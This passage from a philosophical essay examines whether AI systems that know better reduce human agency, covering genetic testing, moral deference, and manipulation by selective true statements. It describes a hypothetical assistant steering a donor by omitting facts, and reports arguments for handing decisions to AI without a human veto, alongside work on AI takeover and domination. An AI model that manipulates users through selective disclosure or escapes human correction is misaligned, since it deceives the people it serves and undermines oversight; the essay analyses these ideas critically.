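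*Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* reports that people who decline the test often worry about their children or fear a bad result. In a Slovak survey, *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington's Disease and Incentives to Improve Care*, respondents at risk feared stigma and information they could not take back. But 70.5 per cent of the British tests were taken mainly to reduce uncertainty. A positive result only partly does this, because carriers still do not know when their symptoms will start or how fast they will progress (*Exploring mutation carriers' preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions*).

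The fear of irreversible information is partly a concern about freedom. Waiting to take the test keeps an option open, because a person can take it later but can't go back to not knowing the result. Waiting can also close other options. For example, a person who waits until she has had children can no longer use the result to decide whether to have them.

The worry about stigma is reasonable, but avoiding the test may do little to prevent it. The Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic discrimination of people with family history of Huntington's disease* summarises a Canadian study which found that insurers, relatives and friends often discriminated against people at risk, and did so because of family history rather than test results.

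People who take the test also seem to cope better than one might expect. In 1992 Wiggins and colleagues reported that Canadians who had learned that they probably carried the gene were, on average, no more distressed a year later than before the test. But these people had chosen to find out. *Quality of Life in Prodromal HD* notes that people who seek testing may be more resilient than others at risk, and according to *Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease*, researchers have largely ignored the wellbeing of people who don't seek it. So nobody knows how the people who declined would have coped with the result.

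### Is there a right not to know?

In its 1997 declaration on the human genome, UNESCO called for respecting each person's right to decide whether to learn the results of a genetic test. Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy supports such a right. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood argued in 2001 that it does not, because people who lack information relevant to their choices are less able to govern their own lives. Roberto Andorno replied in 2004 that deciding what to learn about oneself is an exercise of autonomy. He thought that the right applies only if the person has expressed a wish not to know, and that it can be overridden to prevent serious harm to someone else.

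Harris and Keywood are right that a woman who doesn't know whether she will develop Huntington's is less able to plan, but it doesn't follow that anyone may tell her against her will. She could become better able to act effectively and still lose control over a decision she had good reason to regard as hers. This argument is about who decides, so it applies even if the truth would do her good.

Nobody in a family can completely control such decisions. Suppose a man's maternal grandfather had Huntington's, and his mother does not want to know whether she inherited the variant. If he takes the test and it is positive, she almost certainly carries it too. He can try to keep the result from her, but she may guess it from his face.

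### Does it matter that the truth came from an AI?

None of these problems arises in version 1. Mara asked what her money achieved, so she chose what to learn. Nobody withdrew an offer or made a threat because she had read the report, and she is as capable of helping animals as she was before. For these reasons, the report did not make her less free. Its truth alone doesn't explain this, because the same report might have made her less free if she had told the system that she didn't want to compare charities, or if it had left her so discouraged that she stopped giving altogether.

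The source of a truth often makes no difference. The forecast would have ruined the farmers' contract whether it came from an AI system, a neighbour or a barometer. The climber would have frozen no matter who told her the grade. But an AI system that talks to both farmers can give them the forecast on the same morning, before either has thought of signing a contract. And a system that has information about how a student reacts to forecasts may be the only source able to predict that either of two different forecasts would come true if the student heard it.

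The greatest difference may be in people's control over what they learn. A person at risk of Huntington's usually has to go to a clinic to find out. Under guidelines that many European countries follow, she can leave the process at any stage and come back years later. Suppose an assistant notices changes in Mara's typing that suggest the early stages of the disease. It could tell her in one sentence, before she knew there was anything to decide. If it says nothing, it also makes the decision for her. It could first ask whether she wants to hear about possible signs of illness, but if it has never asked before, the question will be a strong hint that it has noticed some. It would do better to ask all its users when they sign up, before it has noticed anything.

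## Does an AI that knows better what matters take away our agency?

If an AI system on a planet too distant for any signal to reach Earth judged perfectly how much a hen's pain matters, it could not reduce Mara's agency, because she would want, believe and do exactly what she would have without it. The same would be true if the system were in the next town but nothing ever passed between it and her. So if a system with normative superiority takes something away from people, it must do so through some relation to them, and not just by being the better judge.

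This argument supports the first half of the reply. A critic might object that people lose something by learning that such a system exists. Mara might stop thinking about which animals to help because the system has already worked out the answer. But her belief about the system is the cause of her discouragement, and a false rumour that such a system existed would discourage her just as much.

Nobody could blame Mara for failing to consult the better judge on the distant planet, but if the same judge is on her phone, it may be careless of her not to ask. That gives her a new reason to ask, but she still decides whether to do so.

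What she could lose depends on whether the system shows her its reasons, she takes its word, or it makes decisions that bind her whether or not she agrees.

### Seeing the reasons for oneself

In version 4, Mara could not follow the moral argument. Suppose the system instead explains it better, by asking what she would think of someone who kept a dog in a cage too small for it to turn round in. She is appalled, looks for a difference that would make the same treatment acceptable for a hen, and finds none. She now wants to help hens for a reason she understands, and she would reconsider if anyone showed her a difference she had missed. Even if the argument is so good that she cannot help accepting it, Wolf would say she is no less free.

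*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes cooperative testimony from testimony that a listener mostly defers to, and argues that the cooperative kind can give people moral understanding. But someone can follow an argument without being able to tell whether it is sound. People who first hear Zeno's argument that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise often follow every step but can't find the mistake. If the system argues much better than Mara does, it might have built an equally convincing case for giving everything to the dogs. Her failure to find a flaw is then only weak evidence that the argument is sound, and she is partly trusting the system to have chosen a sound one.

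### Taking someone's word for what is right

If a vet tells Mara that hens feel pain, she would be silly to insist on finding out for herself. But many philosophers think it would be odd for her to take someone's word in the same way on whether that pain matters. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls this the puzzle of pure moral testimony, meaning moral claims made without reasons. It is puzzling because Mara could gain moral knowledge by believing a reliable adviser, so it is hard to see what could be wrong with believing one.

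Hills's own answer is that testimony can pass on moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding, which consists of a set of abilities. Someone who understands why it is wrong to cage hens can follow an explanation of this and give one in her own words. She can work out from the reasons that it is wrong, or give the reasons if she already knows that it is wrong, and she can do both in similar cases, such as caging rabbits. People gain these abilities through practice, as they learn to swim.

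Hills thinks understanding matters partly because it lets people judge new cases correctly and partly because it affects the moral worth of what they do. If a shopkeeper gives the right change only because someone told him to, he does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

Suppose the system in version 4 was right about hens. A year later, the hen charity decides to campaign for larger cages instead of a ban. If Mara understood why hens matter, she could consider whether this was a betrayal or a sensible first step. Because she doesn't, she has to ask the system again. That limits her agency, since she can't adapt her goal to new circumstances by herself. But deferring did not cause the limit, because she understood no more before she asked. Knowing the answer may even help her find the reasons for it. She would lose something only if taking the system's word led her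 to stop looking for those reasons.

Robert Howell thinks the problem with deferring is about a person's character. As Hills reports his view, someone may learn from testimony that she should help the needy but not feel moved to help, or not connect what she learned to her other beliefs. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell allows that people who can't easily learn a moral fact another way should perhaps almost always defer, because otherwise they are likely to do wrong. He still thinks it would have been better to reach the same knowledge without deferring.

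Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than other testimony. She describes Susan, whose friends have been playing pranks on a new girl in her class. Susan can't tell whether they are teasing the girl or bullying her, so she asks someone whose judgement she trusts. Sliwa thinks this is sensible, because Susan may be too ready to excuse her friends. An adviser may also be better at telling teasing from bullying, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Sliwa grants that some cases are disturbing, such as that of Sam, who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child. She thinks Sam was right to believe the answer, and that the case is disturbing because he needed to ask.

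In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people must minimise their risk of doing wrong, at least when all else is equal, so they sometimes have a duty to defer to a moral expert.

The two sides are closer than they appear. Hills accepts that people with poor moral judgement may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Sarah McGrath, whom other philosophers often count among the critics of deference, used the puzzle of why moral deference seems strange to argue against moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. Sliwa quotes her as saying that if there are deep and unobvious moral facts, deferring to those who know them should seem no stranger than deferring about geography. McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) endorses one solution as the most promising but does not claim to settle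 the matter. McGrath (2023) says outright that moral deference can be perfectly appropriate. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether even justified deference is less than ideal.

Davia and Palmira suggest in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* that moral deference seems suspicious because it is suspicious to defer to someone no better placed to judge than oneself. If they are right, the suspicion should fade once the adviser is clearly a better judge. But Mara only supposed that the system knew better. Wiland mentions two familiar difficulties in *Moral advice and joint agency*. Moral advisers may have agendas of their own, and someone who doesn't know what to do is badly placed to choose between advisers who disagree. Both difficulties apply to AI systems, since companies build them for their own purposes and two systems may give Mara different answers.

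### When another's judgement replaces one's own

When Mara took the system's word, she did not weigh its view against her own. Two philosophers, Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, have defended this way of responding to an authority. Raz held that a practical authority is normally legitimate if people will act better on the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by judging for themselves. People should then let its directive replace those reasons instead of weighing it alongside them. If two neighbours take a quarrel to an arbitrator and then weigh her ruling against the arguments they started with, they might as well not have gone to her. Zagzebski applied the same idea to beliefs in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*.

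In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out the track-record argument for their view. Suppose Mara answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no moral questions correctly, the system answers 90 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 63 questions and disagree on 34, of which the system will be right on 27 and Mara on 7. She will be right 90 times if she always follows the system, but can expect to be right only 80 times if she tosses a coin whenever they disagree.

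One objection is that an authority may not have considered everything the other person knows. Suppose that in 5 of the disagreements Mara knows something relevant that the system doesn't, and that she is right in 4 of them. If she overrides the system only in those 5 cases, she will be right 93 times. So letting its judgement replace hers is the best policy only if she can't tell in which cases she knows something it doesn't.

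Critics also worry about people who trust the wrong authority. If someone grows up in a cult and lets its leaders' word replace her own reasons, she has no reasons left that could show her they are frauds. Even when the authority is right, a person who defers like this has given up her own reasons and may not have been given any others.

Lange argues that all these problems get worse with opaque AI systems. The systems' good record encourages users to assume they have already taken everything into account. The systems can also influence what else people read, which makes errors harder to notice. A doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis is left with a conclusion she cannot support. Lange adds that these systems show no hesitation or self-doubt. That is less true of conversational systems, which can express doubt and offer reasons, although those reasons may not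 be what produced the answer.

Lange proposes instead that users treat the system's output as one weighty reason among others. They should withhold or reconsider their deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have reasons that the system probably did not consider. Otherwise they should defer, which in ordinary cases is close to what Raz and Zagzebski recommend.

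For Mara, the condition about validation matters most. Doctors can check a system's reading of a scan against a biopsy, but nobody has a similar test for how much a hen's pain matters. Under Lange's conditions, Mara should not defer in version 4, even if the system is the better judge, unless someone finds another way to establish a track record in ethics. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) say in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that AI systems people rely on for knowledge should demonstrate competence and make falsifiable claims, but these requirements are also hard to meet for moral judgements.

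Raz also recognised that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Whom to marry is a common example. If what to care about is another, a system could be right about it every time and still have no authority over Mara.

### When the system decides for everyone

Mara could also lose agency without deferring. Suppose the government lets an AI system allocate all donations to animal causes, and the system closes the shelter to pay for campaigns for hens. Mara still wants what she wanted before, for her own reasons, but she can no longer bring it about.

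In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes power over people from power to do things. One person has power over another if she can get him to do what he otherwise would not. A good basketball coach has this power over her players but does not disempower them, because they consent to it and she uses it for their benefit. The second kind of power is the capacity to do a broad range of things, above all to build a flourishing life. Separately, Bales considers humanity disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People under a generous AI government could therefore have more power to live well than ever before but no influence over where their society was going.

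Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should aim to hand decisions over to AI systems, which could become more virtuous than humans, better at hard decisions and much faster at making them. Advice would not be enough, because people who decide that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and they would probably ignore a system that told them to take wild animals' suffering seriously. Humans should not keep a veto either, because giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve his play. Bentham's Bulldog would delay the handoff until people have strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, are good at philosophy and have made good decisions when less was at stake.

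The essay gives three answers to the objection that this would disenfranchise humans. First, most future minds may be digital, and a world under human control might give them no say. Second, humans could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decide how to use the rest of the universe. Third, taking part in decisions may be valuable only insofar as it improves the results, which would explain why few people object to excluding children from voting.

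Only the last answer denies that humans would lose anything that matters in itself. The example does not support it well, because children grow up and get the vote, and adults can later remove the representatives they elect. The point about digital minds may show that the loss is worth accepting, but it doesn't rule out a loss.

Bentham's Bulldog also considers the worry that the systems would pursue values alien to ours, and replies that over long periods human values will either stay the same or drift. Keeping them the same would be frightening, as it would have been if the ancient Egyptians had permanently fixed everyone's values. If they drift, they will become alien to us with or without a handoff. Bentham's Bulldog adds that people have reason to pursue whatever they would care about if they were wiser and reflected more. But Mara might care how the drift happens. Values that change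 because generations of people argue with their parents have a different claim on those people from values that a government of machines enacts over their objections.

The essay's case for having AI systems govern rather than advise is strongest where people have heard the reasons and still refuse, but that is also where overruling them takes away the most control. Although the essay recommends a legal process for taking power back, people would want to use it mainly when they disagreed with the systems. By the argument about Carlsen, they would then usually be wrong. If they can take power back anyway, they still have a veto over systems that know better.

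### Power that nobody uses

The system on the distant planet had no way to contact Mara. If it could have changed her mind at any moment but chose not to, the argument that she lost nothing would be much weaker.

Philip Pettit's account of freedom explains why. He holds that a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in her choices, even if they never use it. The standard example is a slave whose kind master gives no orders. The slave does as he likes, but only because his master lets him. Bales calls illegitimate power over someone "domination" and reports that Robert Sparrow has extended Pettit's point to AI. Bales thinks that sufficiently powerful AI systems without concern for human flourishing would plausibly dominate people in this sense, even if they never exerted any control.

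According to the reply, the loss of agency comes from persuasion. The strongest objection is that a person can be unfree without being persuaded of anything. On Pettit's account, Mara is unfree if a system could change her mind at will, even if it never does, because she keeps her goals only by its permission.

A defender of the reply can distinguish the power to persuade from normative superiority, since a gifted propagandist may know nothing about what matters and a wise hermit may be unable to convince anybody. The objection therefore doesn't show that being the better judge takes away anyone's agency. It does show that the second half of the reply is too narrow, because the power to persuade may be a problem even when nobody uses it.

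The defender can also question what "at will" means. A mathematics teacher can convince her pupils of a theorem by proving it, but she can't convince them of its opposite that way. Similarly, if the system could move Mara only with sound reasons that she was able to assess, it could convince her only of what those reasons supported. If it could convince her of whatever it chose, it would need some means other than good reasons. So the power that is objectionable on Pettit's account is a power to do more than inform, though the system might still exercise it using only true statements.

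Another answer is that people could control the power. Bales suggests that power is plausibly illegitimate if its holder can use it without regard to the interests of those under it. If Mara and others can inspect the system, correct it and turn it off, it can't do as it pleases with them. The system's virtue alone would not be enough, since the kind master is virtuous too. This is a problem for the handoff argument, which relies heavily on the good character of the systems in charge.

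Finally, the defender can reject Pettit's account. Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that a large enough group of our fellow citizens could always combine against us, so by this standard nobody can ever be free. Some philosophers argue instead that unused power reduces freedom only in proportion to how likely its holder is to use it. On that view, a system that is almost certain not to interfere with Mara's mind barely reduces her freedom. But she would need good evidence that it won't interfere, and a system able to change her mind about anything could also change how she judges that evidence.

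### Old birds and poultry-keepers

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses in an essay on AI, C. S. Lewis proposed a different test for whether someone who shapes other people's values is a tyrant. The test is whether he believes that the same values bind him. Lewis believed in an objective morality that all cultures have recognised, which he called the Tao. A Roman father who believes that it is noble to die for one's country, and teaches this to his son, is passing on what he has received, like an old bird teaching a young one to fly. If he merely thinks it useful for his son to believe it, he is like a poultry-keeper, who treats birds in ways that serve purposes they know nothing about.

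C. S. Lewis feared that a future generation would learn to give its descendants any values it chose. These "conditioners" would no longer think any morality had authority over them, and everyone born later would live by the values the conditioners had picked.

By this test, an AI system that tries to see what matters and helps Mara see it too is an old bird, even if it sees far better than she does. A system that gives her a concern for hens because this suits its developer is a poultry-keeper, even if hens do matter. The contrast fits the reply well, since on this view a teacher may know far more than a student but can still misuse that advantage.

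Carlsmith thinks C. S. Lewis draws the contrast in the wrong place, partly because Lewis treats choosing which people will exist as if it were changing the values of people who already do. Someone who creates Bob, who loves joy, instead of Alice, who loves paperclips, has not broken into Alice's house and altered her brain. Like the compatibilists who defend Ernie's freedom, Carlsmith denies that Bob is a slave just because his creator foresaw his choices.

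This helps with future generations, but Mara already exists. For people like her, Carlsmith relies on ordinary moral norms. It matters whether they consent to a conversation that may change their values, understand what they are getting into, and can leave. The method also matters. He is happy for others to try to change his values with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons directly. He adds that believing in moral truth would not excuse pinning people down and reprogramming them until they saw it. If he is right, C. S. Lewis's test is not enough, because a teacher who sincerely shares the values he teaches can still be a tyrant.

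### If there are no moral truths

We have assumed so far that a system could be right about how much a hen's pain matters. Anti-realists deny that any such truth exists independently of what people value. Carlsmith, who leans towards this view, admits that it makes moral argument harder to distinguish from conditioning. On this view, two people who argue about morality can't be looking together for a truth that neither of them made up. If one changes what the other wants for its own sake, he may seem only to have made the other more like himself.

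Even if there were no moral truths, it would not follow that Mara has good reason to make up her own mind. Hills points out that if no moral judgement were true or better justified than any other, the sensible response would be to stop making moral judgements rather than insist on making one's own.

An anti-realist can still call a system normatively superior if it is better than Mara at working out what follows from what she already cares about. Mara could in principle tell such a system that it had misread her. Carlsmith thinks that helping people see what follows from their own values is the clearest alternative to propaganda that an anti-realist can offer. For society as a whole, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that AI systems could act on a compromise between the moral theories people would reach after ideal reflection, weighted by how many people would accept each one. Some people would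 still live under decisions they reject.

But people's values do not settle every question. Carlsmith says that young children are partly clay, with no fixed values for a parent to discover, and that adults remain partly clay too. If nothing Mara cares about determines whether a hen's pain counts as much as a dog's, the system cannot know the answer better than she does, because there is no answer. If it gave her one anyway, it would be helping to create a value while claiming to report it. It could truthfully tell her only that her values leave the question open.

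## How can someone be steered with nothing but true statements?

According to the reply to the deterministic objection, Mara's loss comes from being persuaded. In version 2, the system did not lie, play on her guilt or ask her to take its word, yet it is natural to say that it manipulated her. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that many ethicists consider manipulation harmful in itself, because manipulated people are not in control of what they do. But the report also calls the line between manipulation and rational persuasion contentious. So before we can say whether the system took anything from Mara, we need to know what it did besides telling her true things.

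### What makes an influence manipulative?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), they mean influence that people are not aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". Version 2 fits this definition well, because Mara doesn't know that the system left anything out. The encyclopedia's counterexamples are nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are easy to notice. When a teenager nags for a new phone, his mother knows what he is doing and may still give in. Mara might likewise notice how often the system in version 3 mentions the hens, and feel just as guilty as if she hadn't noticed.

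Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, proposed in 2016 that an influence is manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. This covers the guilt whether or not Mara notices it. But it also seems to cover someone who wears a good suit to a job interview. The suit is almost no evidence of how he will work, so it influences the employer without giving her much to reflect on, yet few people would call him a manipulator. Version 2 is also difficult for the definition, because Mara thought carefully about everything she heard. Sunstein could answer that she did not reflect sufficiently because she never heard an important fact, but then he would have to say how many facts are enough. In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein argues that manipulation compromises freedom and personal agency. He also doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept,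 but thinks an approximate one is enough for a legal right against manipulation.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do. Mental states have ideals: a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. On Noggle's account, manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of these ideals, as the manipulator sees them. People can therefore manipulate someone with true statements by trying to draw her attention away from what they think matters most. If the system thought the small donors mattered and kept Mara's attention on the cages, it manipulated her without telling her anything false.

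Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, objects that Noggle's account overlooks manipulation meant to benefit the person being manipulated. Suppose the system left out the small donors because it expected Mara to give them too much weight. By its own standards it was improving her judgement, so it did not manipulate her in Noggle's sense, even though she heard the same words.

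Noggle's 2025 book *Manipulation* defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. He extends this to nagging by arguing that people who give in to pressure act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. That is probably true of many parents who buy a phone because their child keeps nagging them. But a mother who decides that a month without nagging is worth 300 euros has not obviously made a mistake, even though her son has manipulated her.

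Gorin describes manipulators who use good reasons. In one case, a man plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months' time. To win your trust, he spends the two months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and facts you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. In another case, a politician who cares only about global warming knows she can't win on it. She campaigns on the most popular policies, argues for them well, and turns to emissions once in office. Gorin thinks she manipulated the voters even if the popular policies were also the right ones. In his view, manipulators care whether a reason will work, not whether it is good, so they use good reasons when those work best.

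These are convincing examples of manipulation, but only the politician's case is also a convincing example of lost agency. She hid her priorities from the voters, so they lost some control over what their government would do. You got two months of good advice and probably made better choices because of it. If you later found the man's diary, you would have every right to feel insulted, but it is hard to name anything you could do before you met him that you couldn't do afterwards.

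Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the value of autonomy has little to do with what is wrong with manipulation in general. A manipulator usually relies on his victim to make her own choice rather than taking it away. Buss also thought that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since people who are falling in love do a good deal of it. Her critics can reply that someone with false beliefs or under pressure is less able to achieve her chosen ends. That seems right, but the loss then comes from the false beliefs or the pressure, and some manipulators use neither.

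Shlomo Cohen reviews the attempts at a definition in *An Elusive Concept* (2025) and suspects that none can succeed. We may not need one for practical purposes. Anne Barnhill suggests, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that we should find the particular feature of an influence that troubles us and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. In version 2, the system chose its facts for their effect on Mara and did not tell her so, either of which might trouble us.

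### Choosing the words and the facts

A speaker can sometimes steer people just by choosing between two ways of stating the same fact. In another of Gorin's cases, Ms Jackson is ninety years old and insists on a scarce and expensive treatment. Her doctor thinks she will not live long enough to benefit. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90 per cent do, and she decides that it is too risky. She wants anything that might extend her life, so by her own values the wording should have made no difference.

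Even if the doctor had to put it one way or the other, that didn't entitle him to choose the wording that would steer Ms Jackson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Gorin adds that the doctor had never intended to provide the treatment, so when Ms Jackson turned it down, she really lost the chance to object to a decision he had already made.

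She could have worked out the survival rate for herself, but nobody can work out a fact without some information to start from. Suppose researchers have carried out ten studies of the hen charity's campaigns. Each study has a two in three chance of a favourable result if the campaigns work, and a one in three chance if they don't. Four studies were favourable and six were unfavourable. Mara begins 50 per cent confident that the campaigns work. The system shows her the four favourable studies, and she assumes there are no others. Each one doubles the odds, which rise from 1:1 to 16:1, so she becomes 94 per cent confident. Each of the six unfavourable studies would have halved the odds, so if she had seen all ten, the odds would have been 1:4 and she would have been 20 per cent confident.

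A more suspicious Mara could reach the right answer without seeing the other six studies. If she knew there were ten in all, and that the system would show her every favourable one, she could infer that the rest were unfavourable. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, listeners who reason this way can force a speaker to disclose everything.

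Suppose an auditor has given the hen charity a score from 1 to 10, and Mara thinks every score is equally likely. The system's goal is to make her estimate of the score as high as possible. It can show her the audit or say nothing, but it can't forge one.

1. If Mara took silence to mean an average score, 5.5, the system would show her any score of 6 or more.
2. Silence would then mean a score from 1 to 5, which is 3 on average, so the system would do better to show her a 4 or a 5.
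3. Silence would then mean a score from 1 to 3, which is 2 on average, so the system would show her a 3.
4. By the same reasoning it would show her a 2, and silence could only mean a 1.

The argument requires that Mara knows the system has seen the audit and knows which way it is trying to steer her. She must also be able to verify what it shows her, and the act of showing it must carry no penalty for the system. She has to draw the right conclusion from silence, and the system has to predict that she will.

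Most of these conditions fail in version 2. Mara did not know that the system's goal was to get her to switch, and she had never considered that the shelter might depend on small donors, so she had little reason to be suspicious when the system didn't mention them. The magazine article was missing the same paragraph, but she would have been better off with it because she could see that somebody had torn the corner off the page.

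### A judge who knows exactly what is happening

Suspicion does not always protect the listener. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who influences a judge without hiding anything from her. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She minds both kinds of error equally, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. The prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, guilty or not. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, so without further evidence the judge would acquit everyone.

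The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and the law makes him report the full result. He chooses a test that flags every guilty defendant and flags innocent defendants with a probability of 3/7. When it flags someone, Bayes' rule gives the judge

P(guilty | flag) = (1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5,

which is just enough for her to convict. Out of 100 defendants, the test flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge therefore convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty. A perfectly accurate test would have got the prosecutor only 30 convictions.

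No test can change what a rational judge believes on average. Here she ends up 50 per cent sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40, so the average is still 30 per cent. But she convicts whenever she reaches 50 per cent and acquits whenever she is below it. The prosecutor therefore loses nothing by making her certain that the 40 defendants she acquits are innocent, and doing so lets him raise her belief to 50 per cent in the other 60 cases. The method also works without an exact tie. If the test flagged innocent defendants with a probability of 0.4, the judge would be almost 52 per cent sure of guilt whenever she convicted, and he would still get 58 convictions.

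Before the test, the judge was right about the 70 innocent defendants and wrong about the 30 guilty ones. Now she is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, which is still 70 out of 100. This agrees with Good's theorem, since the free information did not make her do worse on average, but all the benefit went to the prosecutor.

It is hard to argue that the judge has lost agency. She achieves her aim as often as before, she reasons perfectly, and she knows how the test works and why the prosecutor chose it. The 30 innocent defendants she convicts do have a serious complaint, because she would have acquitted them all without the test.

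The prosecutor has nevertheless gained power over her verdicts. By choosing other tests, he could have produced any number of convictions up to 60, and the judge would have drawn the correct conclusion from the evidence each time. He can do this because he controls the inquiry, and she would not have to depend on his tests if she could order her own. But she could not order tests before he came along, so he has not taken that control from her.

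She may also be able to get more information from the prosecutor by demanding stronger evidence. If she announces that she will convict only when guilt is at least 90 per cent likely, his best test flags the 30 guilty defendants and about 3 innocent ones, and she reaches the right verdict in about 97 cases out of 100. But the announcement is hard to keep to, because if he brings her someone who is 60 per cent likely to be guilty, she does better by her own standards to convict. If he expects her to give in, he has no reason to order the more accurate test.

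Kamenica (2019) explains that the outcome is the same even if the law doesn't make the prosecutor report everything he finds, provided that the judge sees how much he chose to find out and can verify anything he shows her. She can then treat his silence as bad news for his case, as Mara could with the audit. But she still learns only what the prosecutor knows, and he has deliberately limited what he finds out.

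Similarly, an AI system that searches for information for Mara could report everything it finds and still favour the hens through its choice of what to look for. The model is hard to apply to real conversations, however. An economist who applies it to worries about persuasive AI in a forum post, also called *Bayesian Persuasion*, expects that in most cases it will be practically impossible to define all the possible states of the world. More importantly, Mara, unlike the judge, doesn't know how the system chose what to tell her.

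### Can an honest argument be disrespectful?

Suppose Mara tells an assistant she has thought it over and is staying with the shelter, and it responds with a fair and complete argument for giving to the hens. It conceals nothing, and she can assess every step. Under most of the accounts of manipulation, this would not be manipulative, but Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that even giving someone reasons can be paternalistic. He has in mind cases in which the speaker distrusts the other person's ability to decide, conveys this distrust by giving the reasons, and intrudes on a decision that is the other person's to make. For example, an uncle who keeps explaining mortgages to his adult niece may be paternalistic even if all his figures are right.

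*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees that rational persuasion is not always respectful, but holds that when it is wrong, this is because it goes against the person's will. On this view, it matters a great deal whether Mara has told the assistant to drop the subject. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning roughly that it interferes with someone's inquiry in order to improve what she believes or knows.

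The obvious reply to Tsai is that honest advocates and teachers also aim to change people's minds. A teacher who is sure her pupils would get long division wrong on their own does not wrong them by explaining it. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) treats engaging people in persuasion on moral questions as an essential way of recognising their rational agency. If the assistant kept every unwelcome argument from Mara, it would be treating her as unable to cope with one. On Marcia Baron's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulative people go too far in trying to influence others, but people can also do too little, for instance by letting a drunken guest drive home. A rule against all persuasion would have drawbacks for AI systems too. Bengio and colleagues warn that efforts to minimise manipulation could make them less useful, for example as educational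 tools.

Tsai's conditions describe an insult more clearly than a loss of agency. After hearing the assistant's argument, Mara knows more and can still stay with the shelter. But if she was about to compare the charities for herself, she loses something, much as she would if a stranger filled in her crossword. Losing one such chance hardly matters, but an assistant that did this every day could leave her out of practice at making her own comparisons. The assistant could avoid most of the problem by asking whether she wanted to hear the argument.

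### Which parts of persuasion cost agency?

A false belief makes Mara less able to achieve what she wants, whatever its source. But people can create false beliefs using only true statements. In an old story, a captain writes in the ship's log that the mate was drunk today. The next day the mate takes revenge by writing that the captain was sober today, which suggests that he usually isn't. The system in version 2 may have misled Mara about the small donors in the same way.

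Every report leaves things out, so selection alone can't be the problem. The accurate report in version 1 presumably omitted details such as the colour of the shelter's front door, but its omissions did no harm because they were irrelevant to Mara's question. The small donors mattered because someone deciding where her money will do the most good needs to know who else is paying.

Even a slanted selection need not reduce Mara's agency much if she can allow for it. If the system had told her it was going to make the case for the hens, she could have asked somebody at the shelter for the other side. The judge and the suspicious reader of the ten studies both allow for selection, and neither ends up with a belief that the evidence does not support. Concealment matters because it prevents this correction, so it matters much less when there is nothing to correct. If the developer in version 1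 had secretly hoped that Mara would switch, but the report was still complete and fair, she would have lost no agency by not knowing what he hoped.

Openness helps less against bypassing, because Mara may still feel guilty after she understands how the system made her feel that way. Its help against framing is also limited, but less so, because anyone who notices the framing can restate the figure the other way round.

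Aiming to change someone's mind doesn't by itself reduce their agency. Gorin's liar had a bad aim but left his victim better informed, and most teachers have good aims. But the aim does make other losses of agency more likely. A system whose only goal is for Mara to understand the two charities is finished once she does, while a system whose goal is for her to switch has a reason to leave something out if the whole truth would keep her at the shelter.

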